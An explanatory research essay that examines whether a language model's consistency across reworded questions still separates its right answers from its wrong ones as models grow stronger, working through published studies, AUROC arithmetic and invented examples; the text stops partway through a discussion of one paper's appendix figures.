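# Does paraphrase stability still separate right from wrong answers as language models improve?

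## What paraphrase stability is and how its value is measured

Paraphrase stability is the degree to which a language model gives the same answer when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. A model generates each piece of text based on everything before it, so even a rewording that no human reader would care about can change the answer. To check a model's answers, researchers ask the same question in several ways and trust none of the answers much if they disagree. This check does not require knowing the right answer, so it appeals to people who supervise models on questions they cannot answer themselves.

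The check relies on the assumption that a model without the knowledge to answer a question will give different answers when the question is reworded. There is dispute over how far this assumption holds as models improve.

### One question through the check

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) includes a problem from SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic exercises. Buckingham Palace had 317 visitors one day and 295 the day before, and the model has to work out how many more came on the later day. The answer is 22. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a careful version of the check on 13 models and four benchmarks (standard question sets with answer keys). The palace problem would go through its procedure roughly as follows.

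A second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, writes the rewordings. Each request includes either a hint, such as reordering the clauses or using safe synonyms, or a tone, such as formal or casual. One rewording might be "Buckingham Palace had 295 visitors yesterday and 317 today. By how many did the number rise?" A filter then removes near-copies, which are rewordings whose word overlap with the original is 80% or more of the shorter text.

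The next step checks whether the rewording keeps the original meaning. For example, a rewording that asked how many people came over the two days would look harmless but have a different answer, 612. GPT-4.1-mini checks whether the two questions are interchangeable, and a separate model, trained to detect whether one sentence follows from another, checks whether each question follows from the other. A rewording must pass both tests to be kept. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic verdict on 92 to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark, so a few rewordings may still have changed the meaning.

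The model under test then answers the original and every surviving rewording. Faghih and colleagues switch off random sampling so that any difference between answers comes from the wording and not from chance. Answers that differ only in form, such as 0.25 and 1/4, have to count as the same. For free text, Wu and colleagues had another model judge whether two answers were equivalent.

Suppose the model answers 22 to five wordings of the palace problem and 612 to a sixth. Its stability can be scored in several ways. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) counts the distinct answers over an original and five rewordings, which is two in this case. In the paper's multiple-choice tests, the average model gave a single answer to around 70 to 85% of questions. Another score is the share of wordings that get the most common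 answer, here 5/6. A third is the chance that two randomly drawn wordings get the same answer, which is (5/6)² + (1/6)², or 0.72. The crudest is the instability flag, a yes/no mark for whether the model's answers differ across wordings, and the palace problem would be flagged.

Any such score depends on which rewordings are used. In *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems. On three of their four datasets, the model they tested was more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on the human ones. People reword more freely than machines do, so a model that looks stable on machine-written paraphrases may be less stable with actual users.

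### Rewording and resampling

Self-consistency differs from paraphrase stability in that it measures agreement among a model's answers when the same question is asked repeatedly in the same words. These answers can differ because a model normally picks each piece of text at random, with some pieces more likely than others. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) classes both checks as self-consistency, under "answer-based" and "question-based" methods, which makes them easy to confuse.

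A model's answers can agree across repeated samples but differ across paraphrases. If the words "how many more" in the palace problem lead a weak model to add, it may add every time, and all its samples will agree on 612. A wording without "more" might get 22. *SAC3* (2023), which proposed a checker that compares answers to equivalent questions, found that resampling alone was not enough to detect questions that a model consistently gets wrong. It also found that comparing equivalent questions could reduce these persistent errors, possibly because it removes some ambiguity.

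A wrong answer that the model repeats across wordings is a stable error. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) study wrong answers that the model repeats when one wording is sampled many times. They take the model's answer with random sampling off, draw 15 random samples of the same wording, and count the answer as a "self-consistent error" if it is wrong and all 15 samples mean the same thing. Such an answer might still change under a new wording, so their counts are only indirect evidence about paraphrase stability, though I expect the two kinds of error to overlap a good deal.

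Wu and colleagues measure another property, which they call cross-contextual consistency. They put a neutral sentence in front of the unchanged question (for the palace problem, a remark about tourists visiting an ancient castle) and compare the spread of answers with and without that sentence.

### The share of wordings answered correctly

For each question, θ is the share of its wordings that the model answers correctly. Srikanth and colleagues based their formal account of paraphrastic consistency on θ. The model's accuracy A is the average of θ over all questions.

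Now take one question and draw two of its wordings independently. Both answers are right with probability θ², and both are wrong with probability (1 − θ)². Add the two and average over all questions, writing E for the average, and the result is the chance that two wordings agree in correctness:

E[θ² + (1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)]

The right-hand side is the left-hand side multiplied out. θ(1 − θ) is the chance that the first wording gets a right answer and the second a wrong one, and the factor of 2 accounts for the reverse case, where the first answer is wrong and the second is right.

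Models with the same accuracy can differ in agreement. Srikanth and colleagues illustrate this with imaginary models that all score 80%. One gets every wording right on four problems in five and every wording wrong on the rest, so θ is always 1 or 0 and agreement is perfect. Another gets four wordings in five right on every problem, so θ is always 0.8 and agreement is 1 − 2(0.8)(0.2) = 0.68.

The formula is also symmetrical, so a question with θ = 0.9 and a question with θ = 0.1 both score 0.82. This is the source of the difficulty, because high agreement shows that θ is near 0 or 1 but not which. A model that correctly answers 22 to every wording of the palace problem has θ = 1, and it is exactly as stable as a model with θ = 0 that adds instead of subtracting and answers 612 to every wording.

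The tasks in that paper have only two possible answers, so any two wrong answers to the same question are identical. With open-ended questions, a model can be wrong in a different way each time, so θ near 0 does not imply stability. Faghih and colleagues tested the small model Llama-3 8B on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. When the model answered two random wordings of the same problem, one answer was right and the other wrong about 11% of the time, but the answers differed about 45% of the time. Someone without an answer key can see only whether the answers match, which reveals errors that vary across wordings but not a wrong answer that is repeated every time. The check's value therefore depends on how a model's errors divide between these two kinds.

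### Scoring the check against an answer key

To measure the check's value, researchers run it on questions whose answers they know. They look at its discrimination, which is how well a score separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones, question by question. For example, a test might use ten questions, each with an original wording and five rewordings. The model's answer to the original wording is the one being judged, and its stability score is the number of rewordings that get the same answer.

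| Question | Answer to the original | Rewordings that match it | Instability flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | right | 5 each | no |
| 5 | right | 4 | yes |
| 6 and 7 | wrong | 5 each | no |
| 8 | wrong | 3 | yes |
| 9 | wrong | 2 | yes |
| 10 | wrong | 1 | yes |

Three of the five wrong answers are flagged (60%), and so is one of the five right answers (20%). The flag ratio is the first share divided by the second, here 3. The miss rate is the share of wrong answers that are stable and therefore not flagged, here 40%.

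AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the most common measure in this literature, uses the whole score. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The example has 25 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answers to questions 1 to 4 each score higher than three wrong answers and tie with two, which gives 4 points each. The right answer to question 5 scores higher than three and lower than two, which gives 3 points. The total is 19 out of 25, an AUROC of 0.76.

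A yes/no flag has an AUROC too, and it takes a simple form. Let w be the share of wrong answers that carry the flag and r the share of right answers that do. A right answer beats a wrong one when the wrong one has a flag and the right one has none, which happens with probability w(1 − r). They tie when both have a flag or neither does. Counting ties as half,

AUROC = w(1 − r) + ½[wr + (1 − w)(1 − r)] = ½(1 + w − r)

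In the example this is ½(1 + 0.6 − 0.2) = 0.70. The flag does a little worse than the full score because it treats four matches out of five the same as one out of five.

AUROC for a flag depends on the difference between the two shares, while the flag ratio depends on their quotient, so the two measures can move in opposite directions. If the check flags 30% of a stronger model's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, the flag ratio doubles to 6, but AUROC drops to 0.625 and the miss rate rises to 70%. A flag is then stronger evidence of an error, but most errors no longer get one. Claims that the check has improved or decayed therefore need to specify the measure used.

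A ceiling effect or label noise can distort all of these figures. A ceiling effect is the loss of information when almost every item gets the top score, as happens if a model is stable on nearly everything. Label noise consists of errors in a benchmark's answer key, which mark right answers as wrong or wrong answers as right.

Wu and colleagues averaged the AUROC of paraphrase stability over 16 models. The averages range from 0.547 on high-school statistics questions, barely above chance, to 0.841 on SVAMP. Resampling answers to one wording did slightly better than rewording the question on all six of their benchmarks. Asking the models to state their own confidence gave AUROCs close to 0.5 on every benchmark.

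### Comparing models and comparing answers

Discrimination means that a single model's stable answers are right more often than its unstable ones. This is the claim that matters to a person with one model's answer in front of them. It is easily confused with the claim that more accurate models are more stable, which needs separate evidence.

The claim about models has decent support. Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of the Qwen 3 model, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the verdict on the original wording differed from the majority verdict across rewordings for 17.7% of questions with the smallest model and 4.1% with the largest. Reasoning mode, in which the model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, further improved both accuracy and consistency when averaged over their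 benchmarks.

Some of this is arithmetic, though, because the chance that two wordings agree in correctness cannot fall below 1 − 2A(1 − A) for a model with accuracy A. It equals that floor when θ is the same for every question. The floor is 0.5 for a model that is right half the time and 0.905 for one that is right 95% of the time, so a very accurate model has little room to be unstable. Srikanth and colleagues correct for this by measuring the share of the total variance in correctness, A(1 − A), that comes from the wording. When they compared models pretrained on increasing amounts of text, consistency kept rising with accuracy, but past 100 million tokens (word fragments) that share hardly changed. Beyond that point, consistency rose about as much as the gain in accuracy alone would predict.

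Stability doesn't imply accuracy either. In the same paper, a simple bag-of-words classifier, which ignores most word order, was perfectly consistent on one two-choice task but right only about half the time. A model can also be stable by declining to answer. Faghih and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 8B attempted only about 4% of the original questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its verdict shifted between the original and the majority of rewordings on 2.6% of the questions, compared with 13.9% for GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 got 38% of the questions right, while Llama got under 1%.

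As the models in a family get larger, their answers could become more stable across paraphrases while stability becomes a worse check for errors, if the remaining errors also become more stable. High accuracy can hide this, because when a model is right 95% of the time, about 95% of its stable answers will be right even if stability is unrelated to correctness.

Published results differ on whether discrimination holds up in larger models. Tan and colleagues found that in larger Qwen and Llama models, errors that vary between samples became much rarer while self-consistent errors held steady or slightly increased. This suggests that the errors left in strong models will mostly be ones the check cannot detect. Wu and colleagues found that their score generally separated right from wrong answers better in the larger Llama and Mistral models. They argue that once a model is capable enough to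 answer stably, the remaining instability marks fragile answers more clearly. The first result comes from sampling one wording repeatedly and the second from adding sentences before the question, so neither comes from rewording the question itself.

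## The case that stability stops separating right from wrong

People who expect the check to fail on strong models can set out their case in four steps.

1. Stronger models answer more stably.
2. As models improve, the errors that a rewording can shake disappear first.
3. So the errors left in a strong model are mostly stable.
4. So few answers carry an instability flag, and most wrong answers go without one.

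There is good evidence that stronger models are more stable. Faghih and colleagues found this across six sizes of Qwen 3. There is also reason to expect unstable errors to disappear before stable ones. If θ, the share of wordings a model answers correctly, is 0.6, the model evidently has most of what it needs to answer the question, and a little more training may fix the rest. If θ is 0, the model may have absorbed a false belief that is common in its training text, and more text of the same kind can entrench it. Tan and colleagues describe a model that keeps naming aluminium as the lightest widely used structural metal. The right answer is magnesium, but they found the same mistake in blogs and informal articles.

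The argument doesn't require stable errors to become more common. They only have to disappear more slowly than the other errors.

### Three invented models

Suppose three models of increasing strength each answer 10,000 questions, and the check flags the following numbers of answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers with a flag | Right answers with a flag | Flag ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
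| Weak | 60% | 2,800 of 4,000 (70%) | 1,800 of 6,000 (30%) | 2.3 | 0.70 |
| Middling | 85% | 600 of 1,500 (40%) | 850 of 8,500 (10%) | 4 | 0.65 |
| Strong | 97% | 15 of 300 (5%) | 97 of 9,700 (1%) | 5 | 0.52 |

The AUROC column uses the formula for a yes/no flag, ½(1 + w − r), where w and r are the flagged shares of wrong and right answers. For the strong model this is ½(1 + 0.05 − 0.01) = 0.52, barely better than chance. The number of stable errors falls from 1,200 to 900 to 285, but their share of all errors rises from 30% to 60% to 95%.

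Of the strong model's 112 flagged answers, 15 are wrong. A random sample of 112 answers would contain three or four errors on average, so the flag still helps reviewers find errors. But 285 of the model's 300 errors go unflagged, so discarding every flagged answer lowers the error rate only from 3% to 2.9%. With the weak model, the same policy lowers it from 40% to 22%.

"Stops discriminating" can therefore mean two things. A flag may no longer be evidence of an error, in which case the flag ratio falls towards 1, or most errors may go unflagged, in which case the miss rate rises towards 100%. One can happen without the other, as in the example, where the miss rate rises to 95% while the flag ratio more than doubles.

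A high miss rate also limits AUROC. The AUROC of a flag cannot exceed ½(1 + w), where w is the share of wrong answers that carry a flag. If only 5% of wrong answers carry one, the limit is 0.525, even if no right answer does. Once a model answers nearly everything stably, the AUROC must therefore be close to 0.5, even if a flag is strong evidence that an answer is wrong. This ceiling effect is the hardest part of the pessimistic case to dispute.

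The four steps do not show that the flag ratio falls. That would also require wrong answers to become as stable as right ones as models get larger.

### A measurement on two recent models

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on professional finance exams and on calculations from financial tables. They changed each question in up to ten ways, including paraphrasing it, shuffling the answer options, translating it and adding irrelevant text, with three variants of each kind. They scored the agreement among the answers from 0 to 1 and treated 0.8 or more as high.

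In their totals, 801 of 2,014 wrong answers (40%) and 1,577 of 21,156 right ones (7%) score below 0.8. If a score below 0.8 counts as a flag, the flag ratio is 5.3, the AUROC is 0.66 and the miss rate is 60%. The check performs about as well on these models as on the middling invented model, even though they are more accurate, at 91%.

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that most errors score above 0.8, where an agreement-based filter would treat them as reliable, but so do 93% of the right answers. A score below 0.8 was still good evidence of an error, since 34% of those answers were wrong, compared with 5.8% of those above it. Keeping only the higher-scoring answers cut the error rate by about a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%.

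A stricter cut-off hardly helps. Requiring perfect agreement only lowered the share of all answers that were consistent but wrong from 5.24% to 5.05%. The test used just three rewordings, and more might work better. If one rewording in ten would change a wrong answer, that answer has a 73% chance (0.9³) of staying the same across three.

These figures do not isolate paraphrase. One of the ten changes, negation, reverses the question so that a different answer becomes correct, and a model that repeats its answer there has missed the change. The errors counted as consistent were also less uniform than the headline figure implies. In a separate count, 77.7% of the consistent errors had the same wrong answer on every variant, and for paraphrase alone the figure was 68.5%.

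On the questions with free-form answers, 271 of the 327 errors (83%) were highly consistent, a larger share than on any of the three multiple-choice sets. This is surprising because errors ought to vary when there are no options to choose from.

### Errors that survive resampling

The most direct evidence on which errors disappear first comes from Tan and colleagues (EMNLP 2025). They call an error self-consistent if all 15 random samples repeat it, and inconsistent otherwise. To decide whether two answers meant the same thing, they used a language model to test whether each followed from the other.

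They counted both kinds of error in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, on science questions (SciQ) and trivia questions (TriviaQA). Another language model marked the answers against the key, and human reviewers disagreed with only one of the 300 marks they checked. The TriviaQA counts, and the shares calculated from them, are below.

| Model | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent share |
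|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

The share of errors that are self-consistent rises at every step in both families, which fits the pessimistic argument. The researchers' summary, that self-consistent errors stay level or even increase with size, is slightly stronger than these counts support. On TriviaQA, nearly all of the increase is among the smallest models, perhaps because a very small model guesses differently each time while a slightly larger one has picked up a popular wrong answer. Among larger models, both kinds of error become rarer, with self-consistent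 errors falling roughly half as fast. Between 8 and 70 billion parameters, Llama's self-consistent errors fell by 21% and its inconsistent ones by 54%. Between 7 and 72 billion, Qwen's fell by 26% and 58%.

Even in the two largest models, about 70% of errors still varied between samples, whereas 95% of errors are stable in the strong invented model. But the two largest models date from 2024, and the counts don't show how the trend continues in stronger ones. The counts also leave out how often right answers varied, so we can't calculate a flag ratio from them.

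### How four kinds of detector did

Tan and colleagues then tested whether existing methods could tell self-consistent errors from right answers. They used four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and built two test sets from each dataset. All the wrong answers in one set were self-consistent and all those in the other were inconsistent, with equal numbers of wrong answers in each. They tried four types of detector:

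- **Answer probability** is the average log-probability that the model assigned to the pieces of text in its answer.
- **P(True)** is the probability that the model assigns to "True" when someone asks it whether its answer is true.
- **Semantic entropy** measures how widely ten sampled answers spread over different meanings, so it is a form of self-consistency.
- **A probe** is a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, that predicts correctness from the model's internal activations.

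The table shows the average AUROC over the four models and two datasets.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Semantic entropy drops from 0.88 to below chance. The researchers had picked these errors because the model's samples agreed, so a detector that looks for disagreement was bound to do badly on them. If none of the wrong answers vary, w is 0 in the flag formula and the AUROC is ½(1 − r), which cannot exceed 0.5. An AUROC of 0.46 is roughly what to expect if 7% of the right answers vary a little. This would happen with a weak or a strong model, so the result is not evidence that the check decays.

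The results for answer probability have the same problem to a lesser degree, since an answer that appears in every sample is usually one to which the model assigns a high probability. The P(True) and probe results are more informative because neither method depends on agreement between samples. Both do worse on self-consistent errors, which suggests that these errors resemble right answers inside the model as well as in its output. A probe still reaches 0.81, however, so the resemblance isn't complete. Tan and colleagues raised that figure by adding activations from a second model.

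The averages also give a rough estimate of how much the changing mix of errors lowers AUROC. AUROC over all errors is the average of the AUROCs for the two kinds, weighted by how common each kind is. On TriviaQA, the self-consistent share of errors rises from 7% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 29% for the largest. If semantic entropy's AUROC stays at 0.46 for self-consistent errors and 0.88 for the others, this rise lowers its overall AUROC from 0.85 to 0.76, a real loss that still leaves it well above chance (0.5). The true change could be smaller or larger, because this calculation ignores that right answers also become steadier as models grow.

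### From resampling to rewording

Tan and colleagues never reworded a question, and they sampled at a fairly low temperature, 0.5. Temperature controls how often a model departs from its most probable text. When a model chooses between two answers in a single step, a temperature of 0.5 squares their probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If the model would give a wrong answer 90% of the time at temperature 1, it gives that answer 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01) = 98.8% of the time at 0.5. All 15 samples then agree with probability 0.988¹⁵, or about 83%, compared with only 21% at temperature 1. So some of the errors in the self-consistent column may come from questions where the model gave appreciable probability to another answer.

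Taking more samples would not expose many of these errors, since the count of self-consistent errors fell steeply over the first few samples and levelled off after about ten. A new wording might expose some of them, in line with the *SAC3* results, because it changes the probability of each answer. The model that names aluminium as the lightest structural metal will probably do so in any wording. Another of Tan and colleagues' examples is a model that answers "new moon" for the phase when the earth is between the moon and the sun, which is the full moon. That looks more like a mix-up between two similar terms, and a different phrasing might well avoid it.

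An error can also be inconsistent under resampling but stable under paraphrase. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% probability and the right one 40% on every wording of a question. Its random samples will differ, so Tan and colleagues would class the error as inconsistent. But with random sampling off, as in Faghih and colleagues' procedure, the model gives the wrong answer to every wording. A paraphrase check would therefore miss some errors that resampling exposes. The counts by model size are best read as support for the direction of the argument, not as estimates of how many errors a paraphrase check would miss.

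### The same model with reasoning on and off

Models of different sizes can also differ in their training, which makes it hard to say why their errors become more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) avoided this problem by testing the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, which changes how each model answers but not its weights. Althoubi drew eight samples per problem on five benchmarks and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match.

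That chance was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.133. For the smaller model on the MATH-500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the errors in the two modes came from different problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. The increase appeared in all nine cases with enough problems to compare.

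Agreement became a slightly worse guide to correctness when reasoning was turned on, but the pessimistic argument, if complete, predicts a much larger decline. On MATH-500, agreement's AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.918 for the smaller model and from 0.956 to 0.939 for the larger. On the other four benchmarks together, it fell from 0.869 to 0.805 and from 0.893 to 0.830, respectively. Even this drop is uncertain, because it appeared on only three of the five benchmarks individually, and across all eight models in the study agreement worked very slightly better for the reasoning models.

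These are also resampling results, but they show a gap between the third and fourth steps of the argument. A model's wrong answers can become more consistent while remaining less consistent than its right answers, and as long as that difference remains, agreement can rank right answers above wrong ones. The ceiling effect matters only when agreement is so common that it barely differs from one answer to another.

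### More consistent models that make more mistakes

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, reports that the more consistent of two models can be the less reliable one. Mancoridis and Hitzig asked models to produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers its own question. In another, it gives an example of a concept, then judges whether the example is valid. They call agreement between the two steps generator-evaluator self-consistency, but it involves neither repeated samples nor paraphrases.

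The study ran 12 such tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 491 concepts in all. Its medical part used MedMistakes-Validated, a collection of clinical cases in which physicians had confirmed that language models made errors. For each model and medical concept, the study measured how often the model reproduced the known mistakes. It then compared that rate with the agreement score, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while controlling for the model's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical questions.

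Models with higher agreement repeated more of the mistakes. The coefficient was 1.116 on the log-odds scale, so an increase of 0.1 in agreement went with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. The result is statistically significant (p = 0.036) after adjusting for correlation among observations from the same model, but it is based on only ten models.

The relationship disappeared when Mancoridis and Hitzig compared concepts within a single model. The coefficient was 0.147 with a standard error of 0.334, which is indistinguishable from zero. Someone judging one model's answers needs this kind of comparison, and here higher agreement was no sign of either safety or danger. However, the comparison is between concepts rather than individual answers, and the uncertainty leaves room for a moderate effect in either direction.

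The difference between models may also reflect a tendency to approve of whatever they read. In many of the tests, a model counts as consistent if it answers "yes" to a question about its own output, so a model with this tendency would score well. It might also be prone to clinical mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistency. The link between consistency and clinical mistakes also weakened substantially when they removed one test, in which a model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. The study is a good reason not to choose a medical model for its agreement score, but it provides little evidence on whether rewording a question exposes errors.

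### The early results on OPT

Researchers first saw consistency and truthfulness diverge in much weaker models. *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (Raj, Rosati and Majumdar, 2022) tested four sizes of OPT, a family of open models from Meta, on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions meant to elicit common misconceptions. The researchers generated rewordings by machine, filtered them with a paraphrase detector and by hand, and kept 3,962. They also used the detector to judge whether two answers to the same question were equivalent.

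With random sampling off, 27.7% of answer pairs were equivalent for the smallest OPT model tested (125 million parameters) and 37.6% for the largest (2.7 billion). But accuracy on BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to reference answers, fell from 50.0 to 43.6. Consistency didn't rise steadily with size, since the second-smallest model scored only 17.1%. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was an exception, both more consistent and more accurate than all the OPT models, though the researchers tested it on only 100 questions.

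Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, extended the OPT comparison to 6.7 billion parameters and found the same divergence. On reworded questions, the share of equivalent answer pairs rose from 4.1% for the smallest OPT model to 24.4% for the largest, while accuracy, measured by BLEURT score, fell from 48.3 to 42.6. Larger or more heavily trained models from other families were mostly even more consistent, but their accuracy was close to that of the smallest OPT model. The loss of truthfulness therefore did not continue as models improved, and it may have been due in large part to the benchmark, which was built around false beliefs that models learn from human text.

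The 2022 paper also compares questions within a single model, the largest OPT model tested. The correlation between accuracy and consistency, as judged by human annotators, was −0.10 on both accuracy measures. Stability was useless as a sign of truth, as the pessimistic argument predicts for strong models, but this model was very weak. That points to the questions as the cause. A benchmark that selects for popular misconceptions will produce many stable errors however strong the model is.

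One result in the follow-up goes against the argument. Text-davinci-003, a later version of GPT-3 and probably the most capable of the eight models tested, was the only one whose accurate answers were clearly more stable than its answers as a whole. When Raj and colleagues counted only accurate answers to the reworded questions, its consistency rose from 53.9% to 60.4%, while the largest OPT model's fell from 24.4% to 19.7%.

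## The case that stability stays informative or becomes more so

The opposing argument is that stability becomes more informative as models improve. A weak model's answers change across paraphrases both on questions it can answer and on questions it can't, because it misreads sentences, loses track of steps and follows distractions. Instability is therefore weak evidence that an answer is wrong. A strong model makes few of these mistakes. Once its answers are stable on all the questions it can answer, the remaining instability should fall mainly on questions it can't, and should be stronger evidence of a wrong answer.

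Wu and colleagues compare this to cross-examination, where a witness earns trust by giving the same account under different questioning. They also express the idea in logical terms, treating a model as a mixture of views of the world, each with its own probability. They consider an answer well supported if it follows from the question under nearly all of these views. Each new context around the question brings out a different view, so agreement across contexts estimates how much of the mixture supports the answer.

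This reasoning connects stability only to what the model has learned. A misconception the model has learned thoroughly would also have support in every view, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent model can still be wrong. The argument therefore also requires that most of what a strong model has learned thoroughly is true.

### How much room the argument has

Let w and r be the shares of wrong and right answers that are flagged. If this argument is right, r should fall a long way as a model improves, while w stays fairly high. Suppose a weak model has w = 0.8 and r = 0.5, and a strong one has w = 0.6 and r = 0.05. The flag ratio, w/r, rises from 1.6 to 12, and the AUROC, ½(1 + w − r), rises from 0.65 to 0.775. The check misses a larger share of the strong model's errors, but it separates right answers from wrong ones better.

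AUROC rises only if r falls by more percentage points than w, which gets harder as models improve because r cannot go below zero. In the example, the strong model's r can fall by only 5 more points, which would raise AUROC by at most 0.025, while w could still fall by 60. The flag ratio has no such limit, so the optimistic argument is stronger for what a flag indicates about an answer than for how well the check separates right from wrong answers overall.

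### Putting a neutral sentence before the question

The study by Wu and colleagues is the main evidence for this side. Their score for cross-contextual consistency, C3, compares a model's answers to a question with and without a neutral sentence in front of it. GPT-4.1 wrote these sentences, with instructions to stay on the question's topic in 5 to 15 words without supporting or contradicting the answer. The researchers discarded sentences too similar to ones they already had. They then drew 30 answers to the question alone and 30 to the question with a sentence in front, at temperature 1, and a smaller model judged which answers were equivalent.

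An added sentence that gave away the answer or misled the model would spoil the test. To check, the researchers compared the number of correct answers to high-school statistics questions with and without the added sentences. The differences centred on zero for all 26 models tested, so the sentences did not systematically help or hurt, although individual ones may have.

For short answers, the score has a simple form. Let p be the share of samples that give a particular answer to the bare question, and q the share that give it when a sentence comes first. Leaving aside a small correction for sample size,

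C3 = 1 − ½ Σ(p − q)²

where the sum runs over all the different answers. Take the palace problem again. If 27 of 30 samples say 22 and 3 say 612 without the extra sentence, and the split is 15 to 15 with it, each share has moved by 0.4. The sum is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, and C3 is 0.84.

To test whether the score separates right from wrong, the researchers counted a model as right on a question if at least half of its sampled answers were correct. The table gives the score's AUROCs, averaged over the 16 models in the main experiment, beside those for self-consistency.

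| Benchmark | Task | C3 | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Arithmetic problems | 0.917 | 0.861 |
| FActScore | Writing biographies | 0.873 | 0.858 |
| HumanEval | Writing code | 0.847 | 0.812 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 0.823 | 0.792 |
| CommonsenseQA | Multiple choice | 0.722 | 0.643 |
| MMLU statistics | Multiple choice | 0.597 | 0.577 |

C3 beats resampling on every benchmark, by 0.015 to 0.079. Changing the input seems to expose some errors that repeated sampling misses. The added text doesn't have to be well chosen. On SimpleQA, snippets of random web text gave an AUROC of 0.801, compared with 0.823 for GPT-4.1's sentences and 0.833 for sentences from a much smaller model.

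The low figure for statistics illustrates a limit of C3, which can be high on questions that models usually get wrong. When the researchers plotted accuracy against C3 for each question, the statistics benchmark had a noticeable cluster of such questions, which they attribute to misconceptions that the models share.

C3 adds context without changing the question's wording, so these results are only indirect evidence about paraphrase stability. C3 could miss an error caused by a misleading phrase in the question, and an irrelevant sentence might distract a model that handles any rewording well.

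### A shift in answers and a spread of answers

C3 also differs from ordinary consistency because it measures only whether the mix of answers changes between the two conditions, not how mixed the answers were to begin with. This matters for the argument about weak models, because a model that splits evenly between 22 and 612 in both conditions has p = q for both answers and gets a perfect C3 of 1, though it is plainly guessing. By the published formula, a model whose 60 sampled answers are all different also gets a C3 of 1.

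Wu and colleagues also tried a simpler score without this property, the share of answer pairs (one answer from each condition) that agree. It would give the evenly split model 0.5. On SimpleQA its average AUROC was 0.813, close to C3's 0.823, so the choice of score hardly affected the pooled result there. They did not report the simpler score on the other benchmarks or for models of different sizes.

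### The claim that the signal improves with size

C3 generally separated right from wrong answers better in larger Llama models (up to 405 billion parameters) and larger Mistral models, and its scores came closer to the models' actual accuracy.

This is the most direct support for the view that the check improves with capability, but there are reasons for caution. The trend is not uniform. On SimpleQA, C3's AUROC is much lower for the largest Llama than for the smallest. The largest Llama and Mistral models in the study also date from 2024. The researchers tested newer models, including three from the GPT-5 series and Gemini 2.5 Pro, only on the statistics questions. They highlight that average C3 on those questions rises with release date, which shows that newer models answer more stably but not whether their stable answers are right more often than their unstable ones.

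The way C3 treats guessing may also explain the trend. A small model that guesses in the same proportions in both conditions gets a high C3 score, even on some questions it answers wrongly. As models grow and guess less, fewer errors should score highly, and AUROC should rise. A paraphrase check with random sampling off never had this problem, so it would not improve for this reason. Nobody has tested whether this accounts for any of the improvement, but computing the simpler pairwise score for each model size would help show whether it does.

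### The rows labelled "Paraphrasing"

The same study includes a baseline called "Paraphrasing", which covers the same 16 models and six benchmarks, but a pattern in the appendix figures makes them unsafe to use. Reliable figures should be better evidence on rewording, because an AUROC for each model and benchmark would show directly how the check changes with model size.

The study scores each method by AUROC and by the areas under two precision–recall curves, one for finding correct answers and one for finding incorrect ones. On SVAMP, "Paraphrasing" scores exactly 0.020 below self-consistency on all three measures for all 16 models. GPT-4.1, for instance, scores 0.863, 0.971 and 0.709 with self-consistency and 0.843, 0.951 and 0.689 with "Paraphrasing".

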